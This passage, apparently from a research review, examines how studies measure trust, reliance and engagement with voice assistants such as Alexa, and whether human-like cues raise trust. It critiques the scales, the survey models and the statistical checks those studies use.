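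Using a single standard questionnaire also has drawbacks. Godspeed became the usual choice with little evidence of validity, so standardizing can spread a weak scale. A questionnaire general enough for robots will include questions about bodies that make no sense for a smart speaker. If one designed for smart speakers mainly measures fluency, it will be useless to a researcher whose theory is about warmth. And as assistants improve, users may all give the same answer to questions that once distinguished between them.

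Few people will rate 90 statements after a five-minute conversation. Fitrianie and colleagues suggest using the full set of statements for the concepts a study focuses on and a single statement for each of the others. The single statements correlate well with the full sets, at 0.81 on average, but they capture differences less finely. About 29% of answers fell at either end of the scale, compared with 8.5% of scores from the long version. This seems a sensible compromise for voice assistants if researchers leave out the questions on appearance and never rely on a single statement for the concept they care about most.

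Researchers had not settled on one questionnaire by 2025. Fitrianie and colleagues still treat Godspeed as a widely used standard and are comparing their own questionnaire with it. The doctoral dissertation *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens* (Haresamudram, 2025) studies perceived anthropomorphism, perceived mind and trust as separate topics, whereas Godspeed includes "conscious" in its anthropomorphism score. Fitrianie and colleagues want others to add newer agents such as ChatGPT to their reference set. Researchers could already test whether Alexa+ seems more human than the old Alexa by comparing its score with the old Alexa's −0.34, as long as the new raters also watched a short video.

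## How trust, reliance and engagement are measured

Researchers have to ask people whether they trust an assistant, but they can observe whether people rely on it. If they know which of the assistant's answers were right, they can also judge whether that reliance was warranted. Measures of engagement range from people's stated intention to use an assistant to a company's usage logs. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so readers need to know what researchers measured to interpret a claim that human-likeness "increases trust."

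### Two families of trust scale

People can distrust a machine for different reasons. In *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, Edwards and Sanoubari (2019) give the example of a robot that one person considers faulty and another suspects of deception. They found little agreement on what trust in a conversational assistant means or how to measure it. In *Trust in AI chatbots*, Ng and Zhang (2025) found similar inconsistency across 40 articles.

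Many trust scales belong to one of two families. The human family uses the three beliefs from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust between people: competence (which they called ability), integrity and benevolence. The technology family replaces each of these with a quality that a machine can have without having a mind. Lankton and McKnight (2008), in *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, used both in one survey about social networking sites, in which students rated statements on a seven-point scale.

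| Human family | Sample item: "It…" | Technology family | Sample item: "It…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | "is a capable and proficient online social networking provider" | Functionality | "has the functionality I need" |
| Integrity | "keeps its commitments" | Reliability | "is extremely dependable" |
| Benevolence | "acts in my best interest" | Helpfulness | "provides whatever help I need" |

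Lankton and McKnight chose helpfulness because a website cannot care about its users, and they thought it wrong to personify one by assuming it does.

They then analysed the answers of 362 Facebook users to see whether people tell the six beliefs apart. A model with six separate beliefs had a comparative fit index of 0.945, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A model with only two beliefs, one for each family, scored 0.534. Competence correlated 0.65 with functionality, its counterpart in the other family, but only 0.35 with benevolence. Benevolence correlated 0.41 with its own counterpart, helpfulness. Studies that use different families may therefore measure nearly the same belief about ability but rather different beliefs about goodwill.

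The six beliefs are harder to measure for voice assistants than for Facebook. Lankton and McKnight warned that people may not separate them so clearly when a technology has strong human traits. Two of their helpfulness items also mention a "help function", which makes little sense for a product that only responds to requests.

It is also unclear whether owners who agree that Alexa "acts in my best interest" are thinking of the assistant or of Amazon. Seymour and Van Kleek (2021), in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, surveyed 500 British owners and found a correlation of 0.48 between trust in Alexa and trust in Amazon. In interviews for Pitardi and Marriott (2021), *Alexa, she's not human but…*, users directed their privacy worries at the company rather than the assistant. A warmer voice might improve people's opinion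 of Alexa without changing their opinion of Amazon, and a benevolence item that doesn't distinguish between the two could miss this.

Adoption studies tend to define trust in terms of trust between people rather than trust in technology. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles on trust in AI, 11 of them on virtual assistants. Thirteen started from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, three started from the technology version, and another 13 gave no clear definition.

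The questions often cover less than the definition. Pitardi and Marriott describe trust as competence, integrity and benevolence, but users in their survey rated only these three statements in the final trust score:

- "I feel that my voice-based assistant makes truthful claims"
- "I feel that my voice-based assistant is trustworthy"
- "I believe what my voice-based assistant tells me"

Two of the three items are about truthfulness. Someone who believes Alexa's weather forecasts but suspects its shopping advice could still score highly. Seymour and Van Kleek used 15 items from a questionnaire about decision-support software. One of them, "Alexa responds the same way under the same conditions at different times", is about reliability, not honesty. Both papers report results for "trust", although the first measure is mostly about truthfulness and the second includes reliability.

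The choice between a human-like and a system-like trust scale can also change how important trust appears to be. In *Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (2015), Lankton, McKnight and Tripp compared two technologies that differed in how human they seemed. Trust had stronger effects on the outcomes they studied when they measured human-like beliefs for the more human technology and system-like beliefs for the other. This complicates comparisons between old and new assistants. If benevolence predicts use of Alexa+ better than it predicted use of the old Alexa, trust may have become more important, or the questions may suit the new product better.

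### Cognitive and emotional trust

Cognitive trust is a judgement, based on evidence, that the assistant is competent and dependable. Emotional trust, which some researchers call affective trust, is a feeling of security or comfort in depending on it. A typical questionnaire item for cognitive trust would be "this assistant gives accurate answers", and one for emotional trust would be "I feel comfortable relying on this assistant". A nervous flyer who knows the safety statistics has cognitive trust in aeroplanes but lacks emotional trust.

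Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, tested this distinction in an experiment with two commercial product-recommendation programs. When people considered using a program to help them decide, cognitive trust affected their intention both directly and through emotional trust. When they considered letting the program decide for them, cognitive trust affected their intention only through emotional trust. With a voice assistant, these two uses roughly correspond to asking which batteries are best and telling it to order some. If the result carries over, emotional trust should matter more as assistants do more on their owners' behalf.

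Aquilino and colleagues expect emotional trust to matter most for systems that seem human, because people form something like a relationship with them. Yet 43 of the 45 articles measured at least one aspect of cognitive trust, while only 24 measured any aspect of emotional trust. Aquilino and colleagues counted benevolence and care as emotional, which is debatable, since a person can judge an assistant to be benevolent without feeling anything towards it. If human-like cues mainly affect feelings, many studies used questions that could not detect the effect.

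In their review of research on voice marketing, Zantis and Leonidou add behaviour as a third dimension of trust. This makes it harder to test whether trust leads to reliance, because their definition of trust already includes reliance.

### What stands in for engagement and adoption

The easiest measure to collect is stated intention. Pitardi and Marriott's final score used two statements, "It is likely that I will use my voice-based assistant in the future" and "I expect to continue using my voice-based assistant in the future". They dropped a third about using it frequently, so the score measures whether people plan to keep using the assistant but not how much. Someone who sets one timer a week and someone who talks to Alexa all day could both give the top answer.

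Among existing users, the intention measured is an intention to continue using the device, which is a different decision from buying it and may depend on different beliefs. In Lankton and McKnight's Facebook survey, intention to continue correlated 0.39 with functionality and 0.36 with competence, but only 0.17 to 0.24 with the other four beliefs. The correlation depended more on whether a belief concerned ability than on which family of scale it came from.

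Asking people what they already do comes closer to measuring behaviour. *Understanding and Enhancing Human Voice Assistant Collaboration* introduces a 30-item scale of how intensively and productively people work with their assistants, with a 12-item short version. The researchers developed it in two surveys of about 320 people each. People with higher scores were more accepting of technology and less committed to controlling their data. But the answers still rely on memory, and few people could say how often they spoke to a smart speaker last week.

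Purchases are real behaviour and involve money, but Pitardi and Marriott note that consumers remain reluctant to shop by voice, so researchers may have few purchases to count. A purchase may also require little trust. Seymour and Van Kleek point out that Amazon accepted returns of anything people bought through Alexa, so a buyer who chose badly lost mostly time.

Disclosure, meaning how much personal information people give the assistant, is a similarly weak measure of trust. Pitardi and Marriott cite a study by Chung-Wha Ki and colleagues in which people disclosed more to assistants that felt more like para-social companions. But owners often don't realise that the company processes their recordings on its own computers. They may talk freely because they think nobody else is listening, not because they trust the company.

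Companies have many usage logs, which avoid the problems of memory and politeness but don't record why people made each request. An owner who has to say "turn off the lamp" three times generates three requests, so a worse assistant can appear to have more engaged users. A family speaker's log also combines requests from several people, only one of whom may have answered the researcher's questionnaire.

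### Two rates for reliance

To measure reliance properly, a researcher needs a set of answers that includes some wrong ones and a record of which answers people followed. Two rates then describe the result:

- Overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose two assistants each give 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The numbers are invented.

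| | Users of assistant A | Users of assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All answers followed | 78% | 90% |
| Right answers rejected | 10% | 5% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | **30%** | **70%** |

Assistant B looks more trusted because its users follow 90% of its answers. But they accept 70% of its errors, compared with 30% for A. They also reject fewer right answers, 4 instead of 8. Overall, A's users make the right decision 86 times (72 acceptances and 14 rejections), and B's users 82 times (76 and 6).

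That ranking depends on how accurate the assistants are. If both were right 95% of the time and users kept the same habits, B's users would make about 92 right decisions in 100 and A's users 89. The two groups would do equally well if the assistants were right about 89% of the time. The ranking also assumes that accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, which may be true for film recommendations but not for doses of medicine. Researchers should therefore report both rates, the assistant's accuracy and the harm an error would cause.

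Many studies of reliance on AI don't report both overreliance and underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) excluded studies that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI, and found 22 that objectively measured whether people relied on it appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. They conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate, because a person can trust a system highly just for agreeing with them.

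Agreement causes trouble for the two rates as well. As *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes, a person who follows correct advice may have judged it well or may have had the same answer in mind already. Researchers can separate these cases by asking people for their own answer first, then giving the advice, then asking again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the resulting measures. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people changed their answer to match the system's. Two others take account of who was right:

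- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of those where they were right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose all 100 questions were yes-or-no, and B's users already had the right answer for 12 of the 20 that B got wrong. They kept it 6 times, so their relative self-reliance is 50%. Of the 14 wrong answers they accepted, 6 replaced a right answer and the other 8 matched the wrong answer they already had. The overreliance rate of 70% therefore overstates how much B misled them.

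Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step procedure, at least in part. It suits a doctor checking a diagnosis better than someone asking Alexa when the chemist closes, because the person asking Alexa has no answer of their own to compare with hers. For many everyday requests, the two simpler rates are more realistic measures.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a cook guesses 20 minutes, is advised 40 and sets the timer for 35, the estimate has moved 15 minutes out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the cook, not whether it was good.

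### Reliance on assistants that hold a conversation

All these measures assume that the assistant gives one answer and the user accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this assumption fails for large language models. A reply may be partly right, or it may contain arguments for two options without recommending either. A user may accept a reply's reasoning but reject its recommendation. Over a long conversation, the model can also influence how people think about a question before it gives any advice.

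They suggest judging some uses by outcome, such as whether the person achieved what they wanted, and recording whether people check what the model tells them. For factual questions, they suggest controlled studies with planted errors. These will become more necessary as assistants improve, because an assistant that is right 98% of the time gives only two wrong answers in 100, far too few to measure overreliance reliably.

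Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify people's replies to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in ordinary conversation logs. People asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. In the rest they carried on, which Biswas and Lin count as accepting the answer.

An overreliance rate cannot be calculated from the study because nobody recorded which answers were wrong. Someone who continued the chat may also have checked the answer elsewhere or privately dismissed it. The chats were typed, and people may check spoken answers less because there is no link to click.

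### When the same question is in both scores

Some traits that make an assistant seem human are also reasons to trust it. "Can be caring" is one of Moussawi and Koufaris's six statements about human-likeness, and Lankton and McKnight's benevolence items include whether the product is interested in the user's well-being. A person who thinks Alexa is kind will agree with both. If a researcher uses the first to measure human-likeness and the second to measure trust, the two scores will correlate partly because they contain almost the same item.

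A human-likeness scale and a trust scale can correlate substantially just because both ask about warmth. Suppose the first has three questions about natural speech and three about warmth, and the second has three about reliability and three about warmth. If answers about the same topic correlate 0.70 and answers about different topics are unrelated, the two scores correlate 0.44, even though finding the speech natural has nothing to do with finding the assistant reliable.

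Competence causes the same problem. Pitardi and Marriott began with six items on "social cognition", which covers warmth and competence. They dropped four, including "warm" and "with good intentions", and kept "intelligent" and "competent". They treat the result as a social attribute of the assistant, but competence is also one of the three beliefs in their definition of trust. Their trust items don't mention competence, so the overlap is less direct than in the invented example, but people seldom believe an assistant they think is incompetent.

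Seymour and Van Kleek found a correlation of 0.31 between trust in Alexa and seeing it as human. One of their 15 trust items, "Alexa gives me information that is as good as a professional person would give", compares Alexa with a person, so it may also partly measure perceived human-likeness. But this is only one item, and most of the correlation probably has other causes.

Experiments have this problem too. The marketing tutorial *Discriminant Validity* describes a campaign that raises people's scores on a scale of intention to buy green products. Because the scale also picks up concern for the environment, the researcher can't tell which of the two the campaign changed. Similarly, if people hear a warmer voice and then rate the assistant's benevolence, a higher "trust" score may only mean they noticed the warmth.

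Researchers use tests of discriminant validity to check whether two scales measure different things. The most common is the Fornell-Larcker test, which compares the correlation between two scales with the square root of each scale's average variance extracted. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters argue in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales* that this is the wrong standard. The average variance extracted describes how well a scale's questions measure their own trait, not how different that trait is from another. Two scales that each have an average variance extracted of 0.81 would pass with a correlation of 0.88, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.90, even though they are nearly the same scale.

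Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt, in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, propose an alternative, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which performed better in their simulations. It divides the average correlation between questions on different scales by the average correlation between questions on the same scale. With two scales, the divisor is the geometric mean of their two averages. Researchers commonly accept a ratio below 0.85 or 0.90.

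The invented scales pass this test easily. The average correlation is 0.175 between the scales and 0.28 within each, which gives a ratio of 0.63. Cronbach's alpha is 0.70 for both, just at the usual minimum. A low average variance extracted would be a warning, and analyzing all 12 questions together would reveal the cause, because the six warmth questions would form a separate group. The ratio can show that two scales are nearly identical, but not that half their questions are the same. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) recommends judging how serious an overlap is instead of passing or failing a scale, which is more useful here.

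When people answer two scales in one sitting, the scores can correlate even if the scales share no questions, because fondness for the product raises both. Pitardi and Marriott checked for this and found that a single factor accounted for 39% of the variation in all the answers, below the customary limit of 50%. This is weak evidence against the problem, since general fondness could account for much less than half of the variation and still produce a correlation between human-likeness and trust.

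Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting competence, integrity and benevolence separately, and by asking about human-likeness and trust on different days. They can also record how often people accept wrong answers, as the advice-taking experiments do. This overreliance rate does not come from questionnaire answers, so shared items cannot explain a link between it and human-likeness.

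## Surveys of users: what adoption models find

Much of the evidence linking human-likeness to trust comes from adoption surveys. Researchers question people who use an assistant, then estimate which of their beliefs are associated with an intention to keep using it. Many of these surveys build on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. In this model, people who find a product useful and easy to use form a good opinion of it, which leads them to intend to use it. Researchers who study voice assistants add other factors to the model, such as social presence and trust.

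### How answers become a model

Researchers start with a diagram in which each belief is a box and each hypothesis is an arrow between two boxes. They score each box using users' ratings on a short questionnaire scale. Pitardi and Marriott drew 15 arrows, including one from social presence to trust and another from trust to intention.

Software then estimates a path coefficient for every arrow. In the method Pitardi and Marriott used, it looks for the coefficients that best reproduce the correlations in the answers and measures how close they come. Their model fit the data well, with a comparative fit index of 0.971, but the direction of each arrow comes from theory, not the data.

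The outcome that adoption models try to explain also varies. Pitardi and Marriott studied the intention to keep using the assistant. Balakrishnan and Dwivedi (2021), in *Conversational commerce*, studied the intention to buy things through a digital assistant. They used the answers of 440 people to estimate how this intention depends on whether the assistant seems human, intelligent and alive.

### Competence, social presence and trust

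Pitardi and Marriott recruited 466 users in the United Kingdom through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks. They describe this as simple random sampling, but workers on the site choose which tasks to take, so the sample was self-selected. About 60% of the sample were men and 77% were under 40.

The table gives the path coefficients from six beliefs to trust in the assistant and to users' attitude towards using it. An asterisk marks coefficients that were not statistically significant.

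| Belief | Path to trust | Path to attitude |
|---|---|---|
| "Social cognition" | 0.540 | 0.178 |
| Ease of use | 0.323 | 0.119 |
| Social presence | 0.140 | −0.010* |
| Usefulness | −0.015* | 0.136 |
| Enjoyment | −0.078* | 0.338 |
| Privacy concern | −0.004* | −0.112 |

Pitardi and Marriott conclude that trust depends on the assistant's social attributes, by which they mean social presence and social cognition. The table supports this less well than it seems to. Ease of use is not a social attribute, yet its path to trust is more than twice as strong as that of social presence. With its warmth questions removed, the social cognition score also covered only "intelligent" and "competent". It correlated slightly more with usefulness (0.747) than with trust (0.731), so it seems to measure how well users think the assistant works more than whether they see it as a social being.

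That leaves social presence, with a path of 0.140 to trust, as the model's only real test of human-likeness. The plain correlation between social presence and trust was much higher, at 0.448. Most of the difference is due to competence. Users who felt more social presence also tended to rate the assistant as more competent (a correlation of 0.556), and competence has a path of 0.540 to trust, so it contributes about 0.30 (0.556 × 0.540). Ease of use adds about 0.06 in the same way, while usefulness and enjoyment together subtract about 0.05. Added to the direct path of 0.14, these give the observed correlation of 0.45.

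The survey cannot show whether 0.14 or 0.45 better describes the influence of social presence. If an assistant seems more competent because it feels like company, part of the 0.30 is also an effect of social presence, though the model does not show this. If users instead warm to an assistant because it works well, 0.14 is closer to the truth.

One can estimate how much social presence matters for use by multiplying the coefficients along the model's paths. The coefficient is 0.253 from trust to attitude and 0.895 from attitude to intention.

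- Social presence: 0.140 × 0.253 × 0.895 = 0.03
- Competence: 0.540 × 0.253 × 0.895 = 0.12

By this route, a user who is one standard deviation higher on social presence is 0.03 standard deviations higher on intention. If the standard deviation of intention were 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, that would be about a twentieth of a point. Enjoyment, which works through attitude alone, contributes 0.338 × 0.895 = 0.30, nearly ten times as much. If the model's causal paths are right, making an assistant more enjoyable does far more to keep people using it than increasing its social presence, unless social presence is what makes it enjoyable.

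### Why trust has no direct path to intention

Trust correlated with intention at 0.606 but had no significant direct path to it in the same model (−0.032), because attitude accounts for the whole link. Users rated their attitude with statements such as that using the assistant is a good idea, and these ratings correlated with intention at 0.879. The square root of the average variance extracted for attitude was also 0.879, so attitude and intention narrowly fail the Fornell-Larcker test. Users gave almost the same answer about whether using Alexa is a good idea as about whether they expected to go on using it. Once the model holds attitude constant, trust can explain very little of the remaining variation in intention.

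Pitardi and Marriott interviewed 12 people over Skype, for 40 to 100 minutes each, about how they used their assistants and whether they trusted them. Most saw no risk in using an assistant because they didn't use it for anything risky. One man, for example, never bought anything through Alexa, so the worst it could do was set the thermostat wrong. Pitardi and Marriott conclude that people don't need to trust something much when it performs simple tasks.

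If this explanation is right, trust should matter more for newer assistants as owners give them riskier jobs. Repeating the survey with Alexa+ owners would test this, provided its measure of intention was distinct from its measure of attitude.

Other interviews suggest that worry may not stop people from taking risks. McLean, Osei-Frimpong and Barhorst (2021), in *Alexa, do voice assistants influence consumer brand engagement?*, interviewed 21 people about using voice assistants to deal with brands. One woman said she loved Alexa and felt she could trust her, but feared that a hacker might steal her saved payment details. Another called the possible theft of her card details a disaster. Both had continued to buy through Alexa.

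### Trusting Alexa but not Amazon

In Pitardi and Marriott's survey, privacy concern was associated with a slightly worse attitude, but it had no link to trust once the other beliefs were held constant. Their interviews suggest this may be because users blamed the company rather than the assistant. One man said Google knew him better than his wife did, and that the speaker was not what was collecting his data. Another user was surprised by how much data Alexa requested, then decided it made no difference because Amazon already had it. Some were happy to share their data if it brought them more interesting adverts.

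Seymour and Van Kleek argue that it makes little sense to trust Alexa but distrust Amazon, since Amazon receives the recordings. They were encouraged that trust in the two was correlated, but a correlation of 0.48 means the scores share only 23% of their variation, so many owners may still trust one more than the other.

Another, simpler explanation for the missing link is that none of Pitardi and Marriott's final trust questions mentioned personal data, so a user could score highly on trust and still worry about where the recordings go.

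### Human-likeness and closeness

Seymour and Van Kleek measured human-likeness more directly. They surveyed 500 voice assistant owners, 328 of whom had Alexa. Owners rated how well 20 human traits, such as "curious" and "humble", and 10 machine traits, such as "mechanical", described their assistant. They also rated 15 statements about closeness, such as "I'd like to get to know Alexa better", which the researchers had adapted from a questionnaire on relationships between people.

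| Correlation with trust | Alexa owners | Google Assistant owners |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.579 | 0.529 |
| Human traits | 0.306 | 0.199* |
| Machine traits | −0.039* | 0.240 |

The asterisks again mark results that were not statistically significant, but Seymour and Van Kleek set a strict threshold of 1%. The correlation of 0.199 for Google Assistant would have been significant at the usual 5%. They expected a larger sample to confirm it, since the survey had only about 120 to 130 Google Assistant owners. With samples this small, chance could also easily produce the gap between 0.306 and 0.199. The survey therefore gives no good reason to think that human-likeness matters for Alexa but not for Google Assistant.

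Alexa owners who found Alexa more human did not find it any less mechanical (the correlation between human and machine traits was only 0.016). This fits interview research in which users switch between human and mechanical terms.

Closeness correlated with trust much more strongly than human-likeness did. Closeness here mostly means liking, since owners on average slightly agreed that they would get on with Alexa if it were a person (4.29 out of 7) but firmly rejected the idea of feeling guilty for asking too much of it (1.90). With closeness held constant, the correlation between human-likeness and trust falls from 0.31 to about 0.10, so among owners who like Alexa equally well, those who see it as more human trust it hardly any more.

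*How anthropomorphism affects trust in intelligent personal assistants* (Chen and Park, 2021) found the same pattern using a structural equation model of answers from 263 consumers. It found no direct link from anthropomorphism to trust. People who saw the assistant as more human found it more likeable as company (social attraction) and better to work with (task attraction), and both were associated with greater trust.

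Social attraction was the stronger of the two for both cognitive and emotional trust. This seems surprising, since judging an assistant to be accurate should depend more on how well it works than on how likeable it is. Likeable assistants may seem more accurate, or people who like a product may rate everything about it highly. In the second case, the model's separate measures would mostly reflect how much people like the product.

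### From a human voice to shopping

In *The effect of anthropomorphism of virtual voice assistants on perceived safety*, Calahorra-Candao and Martín de Hoyos report an online survey of people in Spain who had some experience of voice assistants, run in June 2022. The published percentages imply about 450 participants, all aged 18 to 50. Each heard Alexa, Google Home or Siri read out several product reviews, without being told which assistant it was, and then rated the assistant on seven-point scales.

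The model is a chain in which a human-like voice leads to social presence, social presence to friendliness, friendliness to perceived safety, and perceived safety to the intention to shop by voice. Each outcome has only one predictor, so the model controls for nothing else, and the path coefficients should equal the simple correlations.

| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Human-like voice → social presence | 0.843 |
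| Social presence → friendliness | 0.766 |
| Friendliness → safety | 0.663 |
| Safety → intention to shop by voice | 0.726 |

These coefficients are far stronger than Pitardi and Marriott's, but some of them link questions that are nearly the same. One statement about the voice was that it "sounds human", and one about social presence was that hearing it feels like listening to a person. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio for these two scales was 0.92, which is above the usual limits but below the looser limit of 0.95 that the researchers applied. The link from friendliness to safety is also partly between two measures of trust, because the friendliness scale includes the statement that the voice would make the user trust the assistant, and the safety scale includes willingness to trust it with personal information.

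The chain also doesn't fully explain the correlation between a human-like voice and the intention to shop. Multiplying the four coefficients gives a predicted correlation of 0.31, but the observed correlation was 0.45. The voice might affect shopping by some other route, or a general liking for the assistant might raise every score.

Calahorra-Candao nevertheless described the result as causal, saying that making assistants seem more human "can significantly impact user behavior" (quoted in Dolan, 2024, *New study shows how human-like qualities of voice assistants influence shopping habits*). The paper acknowledges that the survey was taken at one point in time and recommends tracking the same variables over time.

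### Brands and health advice

After their interviews, McLean and colleagues surveyed 724 people who had used an Amazon Echo for at least a month. The outcome was engagement with brands through Alexa, meaning how much people think about a brand, feel for it and spend time on it. Engagement was positively linked to social presence (coefficient 0.682) and social attraction (0.689), negatively linked to concern about trust (−0.337), and not significantly linked to enjoyment.

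These coefficients cannot be compared with Pitardi and Marriott's because they are too large to be standardised. If the model's eight predictors were uncorrelated, the squares of their standardised coefficients would add up to the share of engagement they explain, which cannot exceed 100%. Here the squares add up to 240%, and the share would be even higher if the predictors rose and fell together. The survey is reasonable evidence that social presence and brand engagement go together, but not that the link is unusually strong.

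The evidence about spending is weaker. Engagement had no significant direct path to the intention to buy from the brand. The indirect path, through the intention to use the brand again, was 0.371 × 0.202 = 0.075.

When the stakes are higher, users may care more about whether the answers are right. In *Healthcare Voice AI Assistants*, Zhan, Abdi and colleagues (2024) described assistants that offer health services to 300 voice assistant users and asked whether they would trust them. Their model included 12 possible influences on trust. According to the abstract, the factors that explain trust are usefulness, credible content, quality compared with a health professional, security and privacy risks, and openness to new technology. The introduction also lists anthropomorphism and ease of use. Human-likeness may therefore play some part in trusting health advice, but the researchers gave it less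 prominence than the other factors.

Privacy risk helped to explain trust in this survey, but not in Pitardi and Marriott's. Health records are more sensitive than thermostat settings, and the trust questions also differed. Zhan and colleagues adapted a scale that covers competence, integrity and benevolence, so people's answers could reflect doubts about whether the assistant would protect their data.

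Zhan and colleagues also cite Pitardi and Marriott as showing that trust is a key contributor to adoption. The citation has some basis, since trust had an indirect effect on intention through attitude of 0.253 × 0.895 = 0.23. But it omits that trust had no direct path to intention and that attitude and intention were almost the same score.

### Does human-likeness cause the trust?

A correlation between human-likeness and trust would also appear if trust came first. An owner whose Alexa has worked well for years may grow fond of it and start to describe it in human terms. Some of Pitardi and Marriott's interviewees based their human descriptions of Alexa on how well it had been working. One said that Alexa was getting cleverer by the day, and another that she was getting dumber.

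Pitardi and Marriott use theory to defend the causal direction in their model. If Nass and Moon are right that people respond socially to a voice without thinking, users feel a sense of company immediately, before they have had time to learn whether the answers are reliable. This argument is good for a first conversation but weaker for owners who have had plenty of time to learn how reliable the answers are.

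Seymour and Van Kleek found some evidence against the reverse explanation. They expected trust to grow as people used their devices for longer, but length of ownership was correlated with neither trust (−0.006) nor human-likeness. However, years of ownership are a poor measure of good experiences. Trust may rise among owners whose assistant works well and fall among those whose assistant does not, which would leave the average unchanged. Seymour and Van Kleek treat the direction of cause as an open question.

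#### One questionnaire for everything

Fondness for the product, a good mood or a habit of agreeing with statements can raise every score a person gives in one questionnaire. Researchers call this common-method bias, and they usually defend their results against it with a statistical check. Pitardi and Marriott's check gave a figure of 39%. McLean and colleagues added a factor connected to every question in their model, and it accounted for 28% of the variation. Both figures are below the customary limit of 50%.

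That 50% limit is much too high. If a shared factor accounts for 28% of the variation in every answer, it gives any two answers a correlation of 0.28, even if they have nothing else in common. Averaging answers into scores raises the correlation further, because it reduces random error but not the shared factor. If two scales have four questions each, and the questions within each scale have an average correlation of 0.60, the shared factor alone would produce a correlation of 0.40 between the two scores. That is higher than the 0.306 Seymour and Van Kleek found between human-likeness and trust. A shared factor at the 50% limit would produce a correlation of 0.71.

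A survey could pass the check and still have a bias as large as these figures. The actual bias may be smaller, because the shared factor may also include real connections between beliefs.

The ratings of machine traits are better evidence that people weren't simply agreeing with everything. People who did so would give Alexa high ratings for both "friendly" and "mechanical", but the human and machine scores were unrelated. This habit therefore cannot explain much of the correlation between human-likeness and trust among Alexa owners. Fondness for Alexa could still explain it, because owners who are fond of Alexa have no particular reason to call it mechanical.

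#### Trust in the company

A third factor may raise both trust and human-likeness scores. Seymour and Van Kleek suspected this because trust, closeness and human-likeness all increased together, and they suggested that personal circumstances such as loneliness might play a part. Trust in Amazon is another candidate, because in their results it correlated with both trust in Alexa (0.483) and seeing Alexa as human (0.333).

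Among owners who trust Amazon equally, the correlation between human-likeness and trust in Alexa, estimated from these figures, falls from 0.31 to about 0.18, or from 9% of the variation to 3%. The correlation between closeness and trust falls proportionally less, from 0.58 to 0.44.

This adjustment is right only if trust in Amazon comes first. If a likeable Alexa makes people think better of Amazon, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Seymour and Van Kleek doubt that this happens, again because people who had owned the device for longer did not trust it more. If they are right, 0.18 is a fairer estimate than 0.31, though other shared causes could reduce it further, such as users' general tendency to anthropomorphize, which neither they nor Pitardi and Marriott measured.

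#### Only the people who stayed

All these surveys recruited people who already used voice assistants or had at least some experience with them, so they mostly missed people who distrusted the idea from the start or who tried Alexa and stopped using it. Seymour and Van Kleek found a hint of this selection in their results. People who had bought their own Echo trusted it more than those who had received it as a gift or lived with the buyer (a correlation of 0.229).

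Leaving these people out can distort the results in either direction. Suppose 400 people try an assistant. Half trust it and half find it human-like, and the two are unrelated, so there are 100 people in each combination. The 100 who neither trust it nor find it human-like then stop using it. Among the remaining users, 100 of the 200 who find it human-like trust it, compared with all 100 of those who don't. A survey of these users would find that human-likeness goes with less trust, even though it has no effect on trust. In real surveys, this kind of selection could hide a positive effect or make it look smaller.

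#### Better designs

Asking the questions at different times reduces some of these problems. Ding and Najaf used a time lag in their study of shopping chatbots, *Interactivity, humanness, and trust*. A delay makes a passing mood or a wish to seem consistent less likely to link the answers. It does not help with lasting influences, such as a person's trust in Amazon, which will probably persist from one month to the next.

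Calahorra-Candao and Martín de Hoyos could have avoided most of these problems, because they assigned the three voices at random. If one group had felt safer than another, the voice would have been the likely cause, although the voices may differ in more than how human they sound. But the comparison they report is between the links in the model, such as the one from friendliness to safety. These links were similar for Alexa, Google Home and Siri, and the researchers concluded that the type of assistant does not influence how safe people feel. This conclusion does not follow, because one voice could make everyone feel safer while the link between friendliness and safety stayed the same.

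## Experiments that vary how human the assistant sounds and behaves

Surveys leave open whether human-likeness causes trust. Researchers can test this by changing one social cue, giving each version of the assistant to a different group and comparing the ratings. The comparison shows whether the change made the assistant seem more human, as intended, and whether it also raised trust. In most of the experiments below, perceived human-likeness changed readily but trust changed much less, except where the new cue also made the assistant seem more competent.

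### Four voices and two bodies

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, showed people a three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Some viewers saw a smart speaker with a ring of lights, and others saw a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. Otto also had one of four male voices:

- a recording of a real man
- the same recording, edited to sound robotic
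- an AI-generated voice from a commercial service
- the less advanced text-to-speech voice that comes with Apple's Mac computers

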